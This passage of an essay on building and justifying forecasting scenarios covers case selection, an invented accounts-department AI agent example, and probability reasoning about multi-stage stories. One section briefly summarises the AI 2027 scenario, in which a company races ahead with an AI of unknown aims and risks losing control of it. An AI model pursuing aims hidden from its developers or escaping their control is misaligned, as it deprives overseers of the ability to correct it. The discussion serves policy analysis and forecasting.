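| Hard | One with paper receipts, staff who rarely answer questions and an anxious auditor | If the agent succeeds here, it will probably succeed in easier firms |

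### Choosing a case for its outcome

In the 1980s many scholars tried to explain why Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico had grown so fast. Governments in all five had kept tight control over workers and unions, so the scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy to grow. But they had studied only fast-growing economies. If other governments repressed workers just as much and their economies stagnated, repression would not explain the growth.

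Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, checked the missing countries. She scored labor repression in each country from 1 (free unions and fairly frequent strikes) to 4 (for example, where unions were illegal or violence against workers was very severe), then compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Among East Asian countries, repression statistically accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. Across a much wider sample of developing countries, it accounted for 7%, and the slope was slightly negative. Among countries at least as advanced as South Korea, it accounted for 1%.

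Researchers can select cases by their outcome without meaning to. A specialist in East Asia hasn't deliberately chosen its countries for their growth. But East Asian economies grew by 5.2% a year on average, and African ones by 1.0%, so choosing that region came close to choosing countries for their high growth.

Geddes argues that the choice of countries can easily create a pattern. She doesn't claim to have disproved the theory, since a link might reappear once somebody allowed for other causes. In the published version of the paper, she re-examined three well-known studies using cases selected without regard to outcome, and the conclusions changed each time.

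An author writing about accounts departments can make the same mistake. If she learns about AI agents from suppliers' websites and conference talks, nearly every firm she hears of will have succeeded. She may notice that they all had tidy records, and conclude that tidy records are what a firm needs. To check this, she would have to look for firms with tidy records that tried an agent and gave up, but suppliers don't write about those.

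Choosing a case by its outcome is sometimes legitimate. Levy notes that only cases where the outcome occurred can refute the claim that some condition is necessary for it. To test whether a firm needs its auditor's consent before it stops checking, for example, a researcher can check whether any of the firms that have stopped did so without consent. Choosing by outcome is also less of a worry when the researcher only wants ideas to test later on other cases.

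### When the author invents the case

Someone who writes a worked scenario about a firm chooses the firm and also decides its features, which changes how she has to justify the choice.

A writer who invents a scenario loses a safeguard that real cases provide. Flyvbjerg cites several experienced researchers who report that studying a real case closely forced them to abandon their earlier beliefs, as happened to him in Aalborg.

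A writer who invents a firm can also give it features that never occur together, whereas a real firm shows that its combination of features is possible. For example, she might give the firm perfect records, an unusually trusting auditor and an insurer who covers every mistake. Each may exist somewhere, but if firms with perfect records mostly have strict auditors, few real firms, if any, will have all three. Borrowing most of the features from one real firm reduces this risk.

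Imagined cases are still legitimate. *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* argues that analysts with few real cases and many possible causes have to reason about imagined cases, and that many statistical studies rely on assumptions about what would have happened in other circumstances. But the evidence that an imagined case is representative has to come from real settings. For each feature that matters, the author should find out how it varies among real firms and say where the imagined firm falls. If she has no evidence, she should call the feature an assumption.

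The logic of hard and favourable cases applies only partly to invented ones. An invented success in a hard case proves nothing, as the table of claims in the previous section shows. An invented failure in a favourable case can still be informative if a documented obstacle causes it. Suppose interviews show that auditors of all kinds insist on a named person approving large payments. The author can then give her firm perfect records and a flawless agent, and show that the firm still needs human checking. Her conclusion extends to messier firms because, as the interviews show, their auditors insist on the same approval.

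### Radiology as a case for AI and jobs

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Anyone who believed that AI would soon replace skilled professionals could reasonably have named radiology as a favourable case. Radiologists work with digital images, and neural networks were best at finding patterns in images. Hospitals held large archives of scans with experts' reports attached, which developers could use for training. In 2017 a Stanford team reported that its system CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists.

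Writing in the magazine *Works in Progress* in September 2025, Deena Mousa described what happened next. American residency programmes, which train doctors in a specialty, offered a record 1,208 radiology positions that year, 4% more than in 2024. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015 before adjusting for inflation, and theirs was the second-best-paid medical specialty in the country. *The New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016, to more than 400.

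This happened even though hospitals were using the technology. The Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, many of them in radiology, and American regulators had cleared hundreds of AI products for the field. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Radiology's record so far is strong evidence against the general claim that professionals' jobs disappear within a few years once AI matches the professionals at their best-known task. AI systems matched radiologists on some narrow tasks early, and employment in the field grew.

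The radiology case counts for less against the broader claim that AI will replace professionals, because radiology favoured replacement only on the technical side. A study at three Canadian hospitals found that radiologists spent about 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as advising other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. Regulators have to approve the software, and a hospital that removes the doctor has to settle who is liable for a missed tumour. Demand for scans has also kept rising, so a faster radiologist reads more of them. Treating radiology as a favourable case for the broader claim would repeat Flyvbjerg's mistake in Aalborg, because the forces against change were unusually strong as well as the force for it.

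So radiology gives little reassurance to a translator or a customer-service agent, who usually needs no licence and whose employer can tolerate more errors. For these occupations we would need to know how much of the job the AI can do, who has to approve its use and whether customers would buy more of the work if it were cheaper. The accounts department falls in between, because the auditor resembles the medical regulator in some ways, but a firm is unlikely to order twice as much bookkeeping if the price halves.

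Who chose the case, and when, also matters. Hinton named radiology before anyone knew the result, so it was a fair test of his forecast. A commentator who picks it today to show that AI doesn't destroy jobs already knows how it has gone so far, so she is choosing by outcome, like the scholars Geddes criticised. The 2025 figures also come from hospitals using AI from 2025 or earlier, so they can't rule out a later fall in employment.

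### What happens when a case has the wrong label

Climate scientists use a small set of standard greenhouse gas pathways so that they can compare results. RCP8.5 is the highest of the four that researchers published in 2011. The 8.5 is the extra heating of the planet in 2100, in watts per square metre. The pathway assumes a large population, slow technical progress, heavy coal use and no climate policy. Its developers placed it at about the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then in the literature, so it is an extreme case even among those.

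Many later studies nevertheless called RCP8.5 "business as usual". The label was easy to adopt because RCP8.5 assumed no climate policy, while the lower pathways were often used to represent a world with some. But readers naturally took the phrase to mean the most likely future without new efforts.

In *Nature* in January 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to presenting RCP8.5 as the expected outcome. They wrote that reaching it would generally require burning five times as much coal by the end of the century, more than some estimates of what miners could recover. They put warming by 2100 at around 3°C under the policies of the time, compared with nearly 5°C under RCP8.5. They thought presenting RCP8.5 as the expected outcome could make the problem look hopeless and so discourage people from acting. It also distorted planning, because anyone weighing the cost of sea walls or crop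 losses needs to know whether a number is a central estimate or a warning.

Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 later that year. They found that its total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the real total. They also judged it the best match among the standard pathways for emissions up to 2050 under existing and announced policies. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on emissions from land use, which are hard to measure, and that expected fossil fuel emissions were well below those in the pathway. Other defenders point out that warming could release carbon from soils and permafrost, so concentrations might be high even if people emit less than in RCP8.5.

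These are reasonable arguments for continuing to study a high pathway, and Hausfather and Peters didn't want scientists to stop. An engineer designing a dam should want to know about a bad case. But the arguments don't justify calling that pathway business as usual in 2100, because fifteen years of similar totals are weak evidence of whether coal use will quintuple by then. Even if all the calculations were correct, the studies would still mislead, because the error was in the description "business as usual", which other people copied.

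Readers will repeat a worked scenario's ending without its caveats, so the writer should say whether the case is ordinary or extreme in the sentence that introduces it.

### A justification in six parts

Qualitative researchers increasingly insist, according to Levy, that anyone who studies a case should justify the choice on theoretical grounds, and they no longer accept that the case is interesting or important. For a worked scenario, a page is usually enough. It should state:

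1. The target population. Levy's version of this question is "what is this a case of?" George and Bennett recall that early case studies of foreign policy were often instructive, but that nobody could easily compare them or build on them.
2. The features on which the result depends. The written-out premises supply most of these.
3. Where the case stands on each feature, with evidence from real settings.
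4. The direction in which the choice biases the result. The author should say whether the outcome is easier or harder to reach here than in most of the population.
5. The cases she considered and rejected, with reasons. This is where a reader can see whether she discarded the ones that would have ended differently.
6. The conclusions she doesn't claim.

A weak justification for the accounts example might read:

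> We follow a typical medium-sized company with 200 employees. Its accounts staff do much the same work as accounts staff anywhere. We have kept our assumptions conservative throughout.

This justification makes no claim that anyone could show to be false. The firm is typical only in size, which may not affect the result. "Conservative" could mean that the agent makes many mistakes or that the auditor is strict, and the reader can't tell which. The justification still sounds careful, and many published scenarios offer less.

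The strong version below is about the same firm. Its evidence is invented, like the company, but an author could collect evidence of this kind in a few weeks.

> Our conclusion covers private British firms with 50 to 500 staff that must have an audit and employ their own accounts staff. It doesn't cover banks, or firms that pay an outside bookkeeper. The result depends on whether software can reach all the records, how often invoices are wrong, whether the auditor demands human review, who pays for mistakes, and whether managers want to cut staff. Our firm keeps its records in one system, as did 35% of the 400 firms in a survey of this group. About 4% of its invoices contain an error, which is close to the survey average. Its auditor accepts unreviewed accounts, but 9 of the 12 audit partners we interviewed said they would refuse. The supplier pays for mistakes up to £50,000, as two suppliers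 now offer to do. We have no evidence about managers, and assume that ours wants to save money. The records and the auditor make success easier here than in most firms, and we know of nothing that makes it harder. We rejected a builder with paper receipts because the agent would have failed at the first stage and we wanted to examine the later ones. We rejected a software company that has already automated its accounts because we heard of it only through its supplier's publicity. We claim that a firm with records like these could stop human checking within three years if its auditor agreed. We don't claim that most firms will, or that firms with several systems could.

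A reader can now dispute particular statements, for example by arguing that 12 audit partners are too few or that the survey missed firms whose records are in the worst state. In the strong version, the author also concedes much more. She began with a claim about company accounts departments in general, but once she had written down where her firm stood, she could defend only a conditional claim about a minority of them. If she still wants the general conclusion, the third item shows that she needs to find out why 9 of the 12 auditors would refuse and what would change their minds. She could also run a second case that includes one of those auditors.

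She may object that she chose the firm because it felt right and that any justification is invented after the fact. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus told Flyvbjerg something similar about cases that people treat as models for a whole field. He thought nobody can really justify an intuition, so "you have to make up reasons, but it won't be the real reasons." Flyvbjerg replied that researchers often choose by intuition but can still be asked for an account that makes sense to their colleagues. Seawright and Gerring also allow researchers to start with a convenient case if they work out afterwards how it compares with the rest. The survey figure of 35% is just as informative if she looked it up after writing the story, as long as she publishes it even if it is inconvenient.

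## Build the case step by step

The author of the accounts example now has a firm and a page of reasons for choosing it. She also has an awkward result from her interviews: 9 of the 12 audit partners would refuse to sign accounts that no employee had reviewed. She still has to write what happens. One way to do it has seven steps:

1. Fix the starting conditions, meaning what is true of every actor on the first day.
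2. Ask what happens next.
3. Ask whether each actor has responded to the others in its own interest.
4. Record the reason and the evidence for each event.
5. Mark the load-bearing details, and the branch points where a different event was possible and would have led elsewhere.
6. Have critics attack the draft.
7. Revise it, and return to the second step.

An author who doesn't fix the starting conditions can change them whenever the story reaches an obstacle. If the agent can't read the firm's paper receipts in month eight, the author could simply add that somebody scanned them years ago. If she wants the firm to have scanned receipts, she has to say so at the start and work forward again, because a firm that scans its receipts may differ in other ways too. The AI Futures Project made this kind of revision when it went back and added verification technology to its story of a pause between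 the United States and China.

Asking what happens next keeps an author from jumping between milestones. The AI Futures Project also asks "is the world in equilibrium?", meaning whether every actor has already taken the actions that best serve its interests, given its limits and what the others have done. For example, an author who invents a treaty on AI safety also has to write what the countries do after signing it. They would have been racing without the treaty, so they are probably looking for ways to break out of it.

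A commenter on the group's post objected that this test fails for leaders who act on ego or whim, and gave American tariffs as an example. The group had partly allowed for this by accepting that actors sometimes fail to serve their own interests, through ignorance or poor coordination, but it asks the author to state the reason. That seems right, although an author could use somebody's mood to explain almost any convenient event. If the plot depends on a whim, she should mark it as a branch point.

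The author can record each event in one line that states who acts, why, and how they know this. "I assumed this" is an acceptable entry, because critics can then see which assumptions to challenge.

### Letting other people attack the draft

*Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)* (2021), the workshop's announcement, says people could join just to criticise. It gives a sample question about a story in which twenty nations promise not to build a certain kind of AI: "could you say more about why and how?" A critic can ask that about any event the author gives no reason for.

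AI Impacts' rule of revising until the criticism dies down is weak, because critics also go quiet when they get bored or share the author's assumptions. Ten software engineers might find nothing wrong with an accounting story that an auditor would reject at the third stage. It is safer to choose critics who know the actors in the story, and to stop revising when they no longer ask why anyone would act that way and instead dispute how likely an event is.

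Lifland and Griffin (2024) describe a more structured version in *Scenario forecasting workshop*. Each participant first wrote a scenario in five stages, running from the present to artificial superintelligence. Participants then reviewed each other's scenarios in groups of three, using conditional forecasts. A reviewer assumed that the scenario had come true up to a given stage, then estimated when superintelligence would arrive. Reviewers made similar estimates of the chance that humanity would lose power and the chance of a good future.

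An author can use questions like these to find where a critic disagrees. Suppose a critic gives the accounts firm a 10% chance of ending human checking within three years. She would raise her estimate to 12% if she learned that the error rate had fallen as the story describes, and to 60% if she learned that the auditor had also signed. Her doubts are mostly about whether the auditor would sign, so that is the stage for the author to research.

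Nearly all of the 23 people who filled in a feedback form said the workshop was a good use of their time, and they generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. Lifland thought its main benefit was to make people do something they had been meaning to do anyway. When Romeo Dean and a fellow organiser ran a version for a student group, they dropped the conditional forecasts about superintelligence and doom, which they thought improved the session. They asked instead for forecasts of seven AI benchmarks, and decided afterwards that about three would have been enough. That people found the day worthwhile is weak evidence that their scenarios improved. But their preference for the writing is encouraging for an author with no group to join, since she can do that part alone.

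### Weaknesses that a concrete story exposes

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (AI Futures Project, October 2025) lists six kinds of weakness that an author can expose by trying to write a plausible scenario in which her policy works.

Writing a scenario can show that a proposal has almost no content. Someone might call for the democratic, multinational development of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). When she tries to write the story, she may find she has no idea who would do what. The group calls this an "applause light", an appeal to values that nobody opposes, though it adds that not every call for such development is one.

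Other proposals depend on a bad analogy with past automation. Government retraining, for example, makes sense when automation creates new jobs for the workers it displaces, as it usually has. If AI automates all knowledge work, office workers might move into manual jobs, or into jobs where customers want a human being. The author then has to ask whether there are enough of these jobs, and how soon automated researchers will develop robots that can do the manual ones.

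A third weakness is a goal whose consequences nobody has worked out. The group quotes the writer Gwern, who imagines that America beats China to AGI and shows off its system. China then declares a national emergency and needs a year to catch up. America could spend that year hacking Chinese AI projects, lobbying the United Nations to ban rival systems, or selling China a licence. It could also do nothing and enjoy economic growth of over 10% until the Chinese systems arrive. People who only want to "win the race" haven't chosen between these options.

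The fourth weakness is optimistic assumptions, such as the treaty that nobody tries to break. Critics can look for others by asking what would happen if the head of the AI company secretly wanted to be a dictator, or if progress were slower than expected and China had time to build its own chip supply chain. The fifth weakness is inconsistency, such as a pause that relies on verification technology that doesn't exist.

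Finally, a proposal can miss the important part of the problem. The group gives the example of legal liability for AI companies, which it tests in its own scenario, *AI 2027*. In the scenario, an American company is using an AI called Agent-4 to speed up its research fiftyfold, without knowing whether Agent-4 shares its aims. A Chinese rival is two months behind. If the company continues, it may lose control of the AI, and if it stops, it gives up its lead. A liability law might have prevented some risky products earlier, but it does little to resolve this choice.

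The group accepts that someone might reject the scenario. A person who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI can expect the courts to survive and award damages, so liability would matter more. Liability could also be one useful part of a larger package. For a modest policy like this, the group suggests finding a scenario in which it makes a difference, then asking how likely that scenario is and how far you had to distort your usual expectations to reach it.

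The examples are short and, as the group says, oversimplified. The group's opponents could write rival stories. For example, a supporter of retraining might describe automation that takes thirty years, which would leave workers time to move to other jobs. But the two sides would then be arguing about how fast automation will happen, which is more useful than arguing about whether AI is "like previous technologies".

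### What the method costs, and what passing the test proves

The AI Futures Project concedes that scenarios have four drawbacks. Readers get stuck on minor details or can't tell the author's firm beliefs from her guesses, and authors can become overconfident. Scenarios also take time to read, so a busy official needs a short list of the main ideas as well.

The group worries most that authors will anchor on their own story. An author's best guess about the future may be quite unlikely, and a policy designed around it may fail if events go differently. The group therefore recommends policies that would work in many plausible worlds, and it writes scenarios with different starting conditions and branch points. Following this advice is demanding for someone who has just spent months on one scenario, although the group also thinks a one-page scenario is better than none.

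Even if an author avoids all of these problems, a plausible scenario in which a policy works is only a minimum requirement, as the group says. The author picks the path, so a plan that succeeds on one path and does great damage on ten others can still pass. For example, a finance director could write a believable story in which she dismisses her whole accounts department and all goes well because her auditor is one of the 3 in 12 who would accept the result, but she would be reckless to dismiss anyone because of that story.

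Failing the test is more informative. The group calls it "a big red flag" if you can't write a scenario in which your policies solve the hard problems. But failing doesn't prove that the policies won't work, since a better-informed writer might find a path you missed.

### A story with responses missing

Citrini Research's memo from an imagined June 2028 follows some actors carefully and leaves out much of what others would do. Its main events run as follows:

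1. AI agents become so good at programming that a competent developer can copy the core of a business software product in weeks.
2. Customers use this as a threat. One large company renews a software contract at a 30% discount.
3. Software companies lose revenue, so they cut staff and spend the savings on AI.
4. Other companies with office staff do the same. A client that cuts 15% of its workforce also cancels 15% of its software licences, which hurts the software companies again.
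5. Consumers' AI agents compare every price and avoid card fees, which ruins businesses that profit from people's habits and impatience.
6. Professionals who lose their jobs spend less. A product manager who earned $180,000 a year now drives for Uber and makes $45,000. Workers like her also push down wages in the jobs they move into.
7. Companies that sell to consumers weaken, and buy more AI to protect their profits.
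8. Software companies default on their loans, and lenders begin to doubt the mortgages of well-paid professionals.

By the end of Citrini's scenario, American unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak. Citrini calls the process "a negative feedback loop with no natural brake".

In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman compares the memo to the radio play of *The War of the Worlds* that panicked some American listeners. After the memo appeared, Heath Terry, an analyst at Citi, told Bloomberg that investors had few strong convictions about AI, so a doomsday scenario was enough to make some of them sell.

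The memo passes the equilibrium test for the companies under threat. Each one cuts staff because its rivals do, and Citrini points out that these individually rational choices add up to a catastrophe. Citrini also addresses the objection that falling demand would slow spending on AI. In its example, a company used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. The company buys far more AI while its total costs fall.

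But the $30 million a year that the employees have lost goes to others. AI suppliers receive $15 million of it, and the company either keeps the other $15 million or passes it on to customers in lower prices. Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) makes the general point that one person's spending is another person's income. Whether the economy collapses depends largely on what the people who now have the $30 million do with it.

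In *Good Things Are Good*, the commentator Josh Barro considers what happens to consumers. With unemployment at 10.2%, most people still have jobs, so he imagines a married couple who are both nurses. They pay less for insurance and holidays, and buying a house costs them 2–3% less because they don't need an agent. They will probably spend the savings, perhaps on renovating their home or on more weeks of summer camp for their children, which creates work for other people. Companies that pay less for software can also afford to hire.

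Citrini answers that the gains go mainly to the owners of AI. Barro replies that this doesn't fit the rest of the memo. In it, new competitors of the delivery company DoorDash pass 90–95% of the delivery fee to their drivers, and companies everywhere get cheaper software, so the gains reach many people.

Other replies concern what firms would do. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, summarises a report by Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities. Flight argues that replacing office workers would take vastly more computing power than is used now. The extra demand would raise the price of computing, and companies would stop replacing people wherever it cost more than the person. He adds that companies have historically adopted new technologies slowly at first. He also cites job postings for software engineers, which were 11% higher in early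 2026 than a year earlier, though that is weak evidence about 2027.

Flight goes too far in claiming that Citrini's crisis requires owners to spend none of their extra income. Total spending would also fall if owners spent noticeably less of each dollar than the employees had, and nobody borrowed and spent what the owners saved. Lichtenberg reports a partial defence of the memo along these lines, based on the decades around 1800 when British output per head rose but wages stagnated. Those decades are evidence that workers can miss out on growth for a long time, but stagnant wages are a much milder problem than the crisis in the memo.

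Citrini's memo includes a government response, in which officials have started to consider proposals but are acting too slowly. In a forum discussion also titled *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, one commenter asked why the US Federal Reserve couldn't fix the problem by creating money and sending it to households. Another answered that there is a big difference between "can" and "will". Even if the authorities were 95% likely to get it right, a 5% chance of disaster would remain, and the memo was about unlikely disasters.

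Professional economists were more critical. The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026) quotes Tyler Cowen, who called the scenario "incorrect right off the bat", and Noah Smith, who dismissed it as a scary bedtime story.

The critics have a good case against "no natural brake", since a single working brake makes the phrase false and the replies identify several. They haven't shown that the crisis is impossible, because the brakes might be too weak or too late. Citrini could have written a version in which each brake fails: the owners save most of their profits, computing power stays cheap, and Congress argues about relief payments for a year. That version would be less alarming, with at least three branch points, but an investor who read it would know what to watch for.

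### The auditor's decision, written out

In the accounts example, the writer could make the same mistake in one sentence. Her first draft of the third stage reads, "After a year of almost perfect books, the auditor agrees that nobody needs to review them." She decides to test this claim by keeping the same firm but giving it one of the 9 audit partners who would refuse to agree, though her evidence, like the firm, is imaginary.

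At the start of this stage, the agent has kept the books for a year and two employees still check its work. They cost the firm £70,000 a year. The auditor gets the same fee whether or not they are there, but if he misses a serious error, he wants to be able to show that somebody looked. Once the author asks what he gains by agreeing, her sentence falls apart. She replaces it with five events:

| Event | Why the actor does it | Evidence | What else could happen |
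|---|---|---|---|
| The finance director asks the auditor to accept unreviewed accounts | To save £70,000 a year | The firm's payroll | She never asks, because the checkers are useful for other work |
| The auditor refuses | He would take on more risk for the same fee | 9 of 12 partners would refuse, and 6 of them gave this reason | Load-bearing: a willing auditor would end the stage here |
| The firm threatens to change auditor | It knows that some would accept | 3 of 12 partners would, but nobody asked whether they have room for new clients | The firm gives up and keeps its checkers |
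| The auditor offers to test 300 entries a year himself for an extra £15,000 | He keeps the client and can show that somebody looked | Two partners suggested it | Load-bearing: his own insurer forbids it |
| The firm accepts and ends its own checking | It still saves £55,000 a year | An assumption about the managers | A cautious director keeps one checker |

She shows this to a retired auditor, who asks what happens if the agent pays a forged invoice for £80,000 in April. The company's auditor won't test his sample until January, so nobody may notice for nine months, and the supplier covers mistakes only up to £50,000. The finance director would surely have thought of this, so in the next draft the director agrees to end the checking only if a named employee approves every payment above £50,000.

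The new version is more believable, but it no longer supports the original claim. An employee approves the large payments, and a human auditor tests a sample of the rest. The author can now claim only that the firm's employees stop reviewing routine entries.

The revision also reveals a problem with the general conclusion. One firm can threaten to move to a willing auditor, but if every firm did so, three quarters of them would be competing for places with the quarter of auditors who are willing. Those auditors might raise their fees or turn clients away, or the unwilling ones might change their minds once they began to lose business. The author can't find out which by following her firm more closely, because a company of 200 people is too small to affect what auditors do.

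## Work out how probable and how typical the case is

Every event in the revised accounts story has a reason and a note of the evidence behind it. But a reader still can't tell whether the whole sequence has one chance in two of happening or one in two hundred, or whether the firm gets through its five stages unusually fast. The author can estimate both, though the results may not be what she hoped for.

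### Multiplying the steps

The probability that several events all happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second if the first has happened, and so on. For three events:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

By the chain rule, the probability of a whole story is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each calculated assuming that the earlier steps have happened. This holds whether or not the steps influence each other. The product shrinks quickly as steps are added. If a story has ten steps, and each is 90% likely given those before it, the whole story has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An author who is confident of every step should therefore still expect that the whole story probably won't happen. For it to have an even chance, the steps would have to average about 93%.

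Details count as steps too. A story in which the auditor charges exactly £15,000 for testing 300 entries is less probable than the same story with the fee left unstated. Adding a detail can never make a story more probable, though in experiments on the conjunction fallacy people often judge as if it did.

### Why the product can be too low

The chain rule is correct, but people often put the wrong numbers into it. In a common error that Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy, someone divides an outcome into stages, gives each a middling probability, multiplies them and concludes that the outcome is very unlikely.

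Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia, takes its main example from the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each, or less than 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of winning the nomination.

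A low figure in August may have been reasonable, as Arbital concedes. Silver's mistake was probably in the later stages, where he needed to ask how Trump would do in a world where he had already succeeded four times. An invented calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that Republican voters will warm to Trump, which would give him a 90% chance at each stage, or that they won't, which would give him 10%. Before the contest, Trump's chance at any one stage is 50%, the same as Silver's figure. But his chance of passing all six is much higher than 2%:

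0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%

After four successes, the analyst is almost certain that the voters like Trump and should give him an 81% chance of passing the last two. The same reasoning applies to the accounts firm. If the bank, the auditor and the insurer have all accepted the agent, someone who expected them to refuse has probably underestimated how far institutions trust software, and should expect less resistance from the managers too.

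Even people who know this tend to adjust too little when they only imagine the earlier successes. They also prefer probabilities near the middle of the range, so dividing an outcome into more stages makes it look less likely, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to keep adding stages. Some stages may also prove unnecessary. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the sixth, a fight at the party convention.

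Yudkowsky recommends never using the method. One of his bad examples was a blog post in which Jeff Kaufman multiplied the chances of each step to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made each estimate conditional on the earlier steps. For example, his figure for the cryonics company going out of business covered only futures in which society hadn't collapsed first. He had left out other routes to revival because he could see only one serious one. He admitted that it is hard to imagine the earlier successes fully, and that his first version had so many categories of "other" problems that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure.

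Kaufman also points out that two failures don't show that the method usually fails. Businesses use it all the time to estimate how many potential customers will complete each step toward a purchase, and he says it does much better than guessing the overall rate.

Kaufman seems right about the method, but it is harder to apply to the future than to his business example. A shop can count how many customers drop out at each step, but nobody has counted how many auditors give way when a client threatens to leave. It is sensible to write down an overall estimate before dividing the outcome into stages. If that estimate was 30% and the stage probabilities multiply to 2%, at least one of the numbers is wrong, and it may be one of the stage probabilities.

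### The story and its conclusion

An author who has worked out the probability of her story may be tempted to treat it as the probability of her conclusion. The negotiation with the auditor shows how far apart they can be. Suppose she gives these chances to the five events, each assuming the ones before it:

- The finance director asks the auditor to accept unreviewed accounts: 90%.
- He refuses, as 9 of the 12 partners said they would: 75%.
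- The firm threatens to change auditor: 50%.
- The auditor offers to test a sample himself: 40%.
- The firm accepts: 80%.

The product is about 11%. But the firm would also get through this stage if it asked and the auditor simply agreed, which has a probability of 90% × 25%, or about 22%. The firm therefore has at least a one-in-three chance of getting through the stage, three times the probability of the version in the story.

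When a story ends with the conclusion coming true, the two probabilities are related as follows:

P(conclusion) = P(story) + P(conclusion by any other route)

So showing that the story is improbable does little to undermine its conclusion, unless the critic also shows that it is improbable that any other route would work. Suppose there are four ways to satisfy auditors in general: they could test a sample themselves, rely on a second AI from a different supplier, buy insurance against the agent's mistakes, or wait for the profession to change its standards. If each has a 30% chance of working and they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. The conclusion would therefore probably be right even though a story about any one route would probably be wrong.

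That 76% is too high if the routes share a weakness. Perhaps none of them can work unless the agent's error rate comes down, and there is a 50% chance that it will. If each route has a 60% chance of working once the error rate is low, its overall chance is still 30%, but the chance that at least one of the four works falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁴), or 49%.

Counting routes can also lead to the opposite mistake to Silver's, which TFD, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, describes in *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*. Someone who lists many routes and slightly overestimates the probability of each will greatly overestimate the probability of the outcome. For instance, ten independent routes at 10% each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, but if the right figure for each is 3%, the chance is only 26%. TFD has rarely seen anyone do this calculation openly.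 More often, a writer just calls the case for something "disjunctive", meaning that it could happen in many ways, and leaves the reader to imagine a high probability.

### The likeliest path is an odd one

An author who knew every probability exactly would still have to decide which path to write. The modal path, which is the single most probable sequence of events, may look very little like what usually happens, even though it is the obvious choice. She can find it, at least when the steps are independent, by choosing the most likely event at each step.

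A story might have twenty independent steps, each with a 70% chance of going as expected and a 30% chance of a surprise. The modal path, the single most probable one, has no surprises and a probability of 0.7²⁰, about 0.08%, or one in 1,250. Any particular path with six surprises is 161 times less probable, but there are 38,760 such paths, and together they have a probability of 19%. The average number of surprises is six, and there is a 78% chance of between four and eight. A scenario that follows the modal path would therefore show readers an unusually predictable world.

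Information theorists describe this with the idea of a typical set. They measure how surprising an event is by −log₂ of its probability, so that less probable events score higher. The average score to expect per step is the entropy, written H:

H = −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits

The typical set contains every sequence whose average score per step is within a small chosen distance of H. The modal path is the most probable sequence, but each of its steps scores only −log₂ 0.7, about 0.51 bits, so it falls outside the set unless that distance is large. As a story gets longer, the probability that real events will form a sequence inside the set approaches 100%. The chance that between 20% and 40% of the steps are surprises is 78% with twenty steps and over 99% with two hundred.

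Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, described a similar problem in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, an author who always writes down the most likely outcome will leave it out every month. But the chance that it happens at least once in three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or 67%. If there were ten unrelated events like this, about seven would probably occur, and the author would have included none of them.

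Lifland called a story written this way "degenerate". He thinks his team probably put too few extraordinary events into *AI 2027*, even though they tried to avoid the problem. Each such event makes the story easier to criticize, because a critic can correctly point out that the particular event is very unlikely.

To get a more typical story, an author could roll a ten-sided die at each of the twenty steps and write in a surprise whenever it shows 1, 2 or 3. She should do this several times, because a conclusion that holds under only one set of surprises is weak. Real surprises are also rarely independent. A recession could disrupt the firm's budget, its supplier and its auditor in the same month, so some futures would contain far more than the six surprises the die produces on average, and others hardly any.

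### Five stages and a deadline

Surprises affect when things happen as well as what happens, and they usually cause delay. A stage expected to take a year can finish at most a year early, but it can easily finish three years late.

A lognormal distribution describes durations like this. It never goes below zero, it has a long tail of slow outcomes, and the logarithm of the duration follows the usual bell curve. Two numbers define it: the median, m, and a measure of spread, σ (sigma). Suppose that each of the five stages in the accounts example has a median of 12 months and a σ of 0.8, which gives it about a two-thirds chance of taking between 5 and 27 months. The likeliest duration of one stage and its mean are then:

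likeliest duration = m × e^(−σ²) = 12 × e^(−0.64) ≈ 6.3 months

mean = m × e^(σ²/2) = 12 × e^(0.32) ≈ 16.5 months

If the five stages follow one another and the author gives each its likeliest duration, 6.3 months, her firm finishes in about 32 months, comfortably within her three-year deadline. Each duration looks defensible, but each stage has only a 21% chance of finishing that fast.

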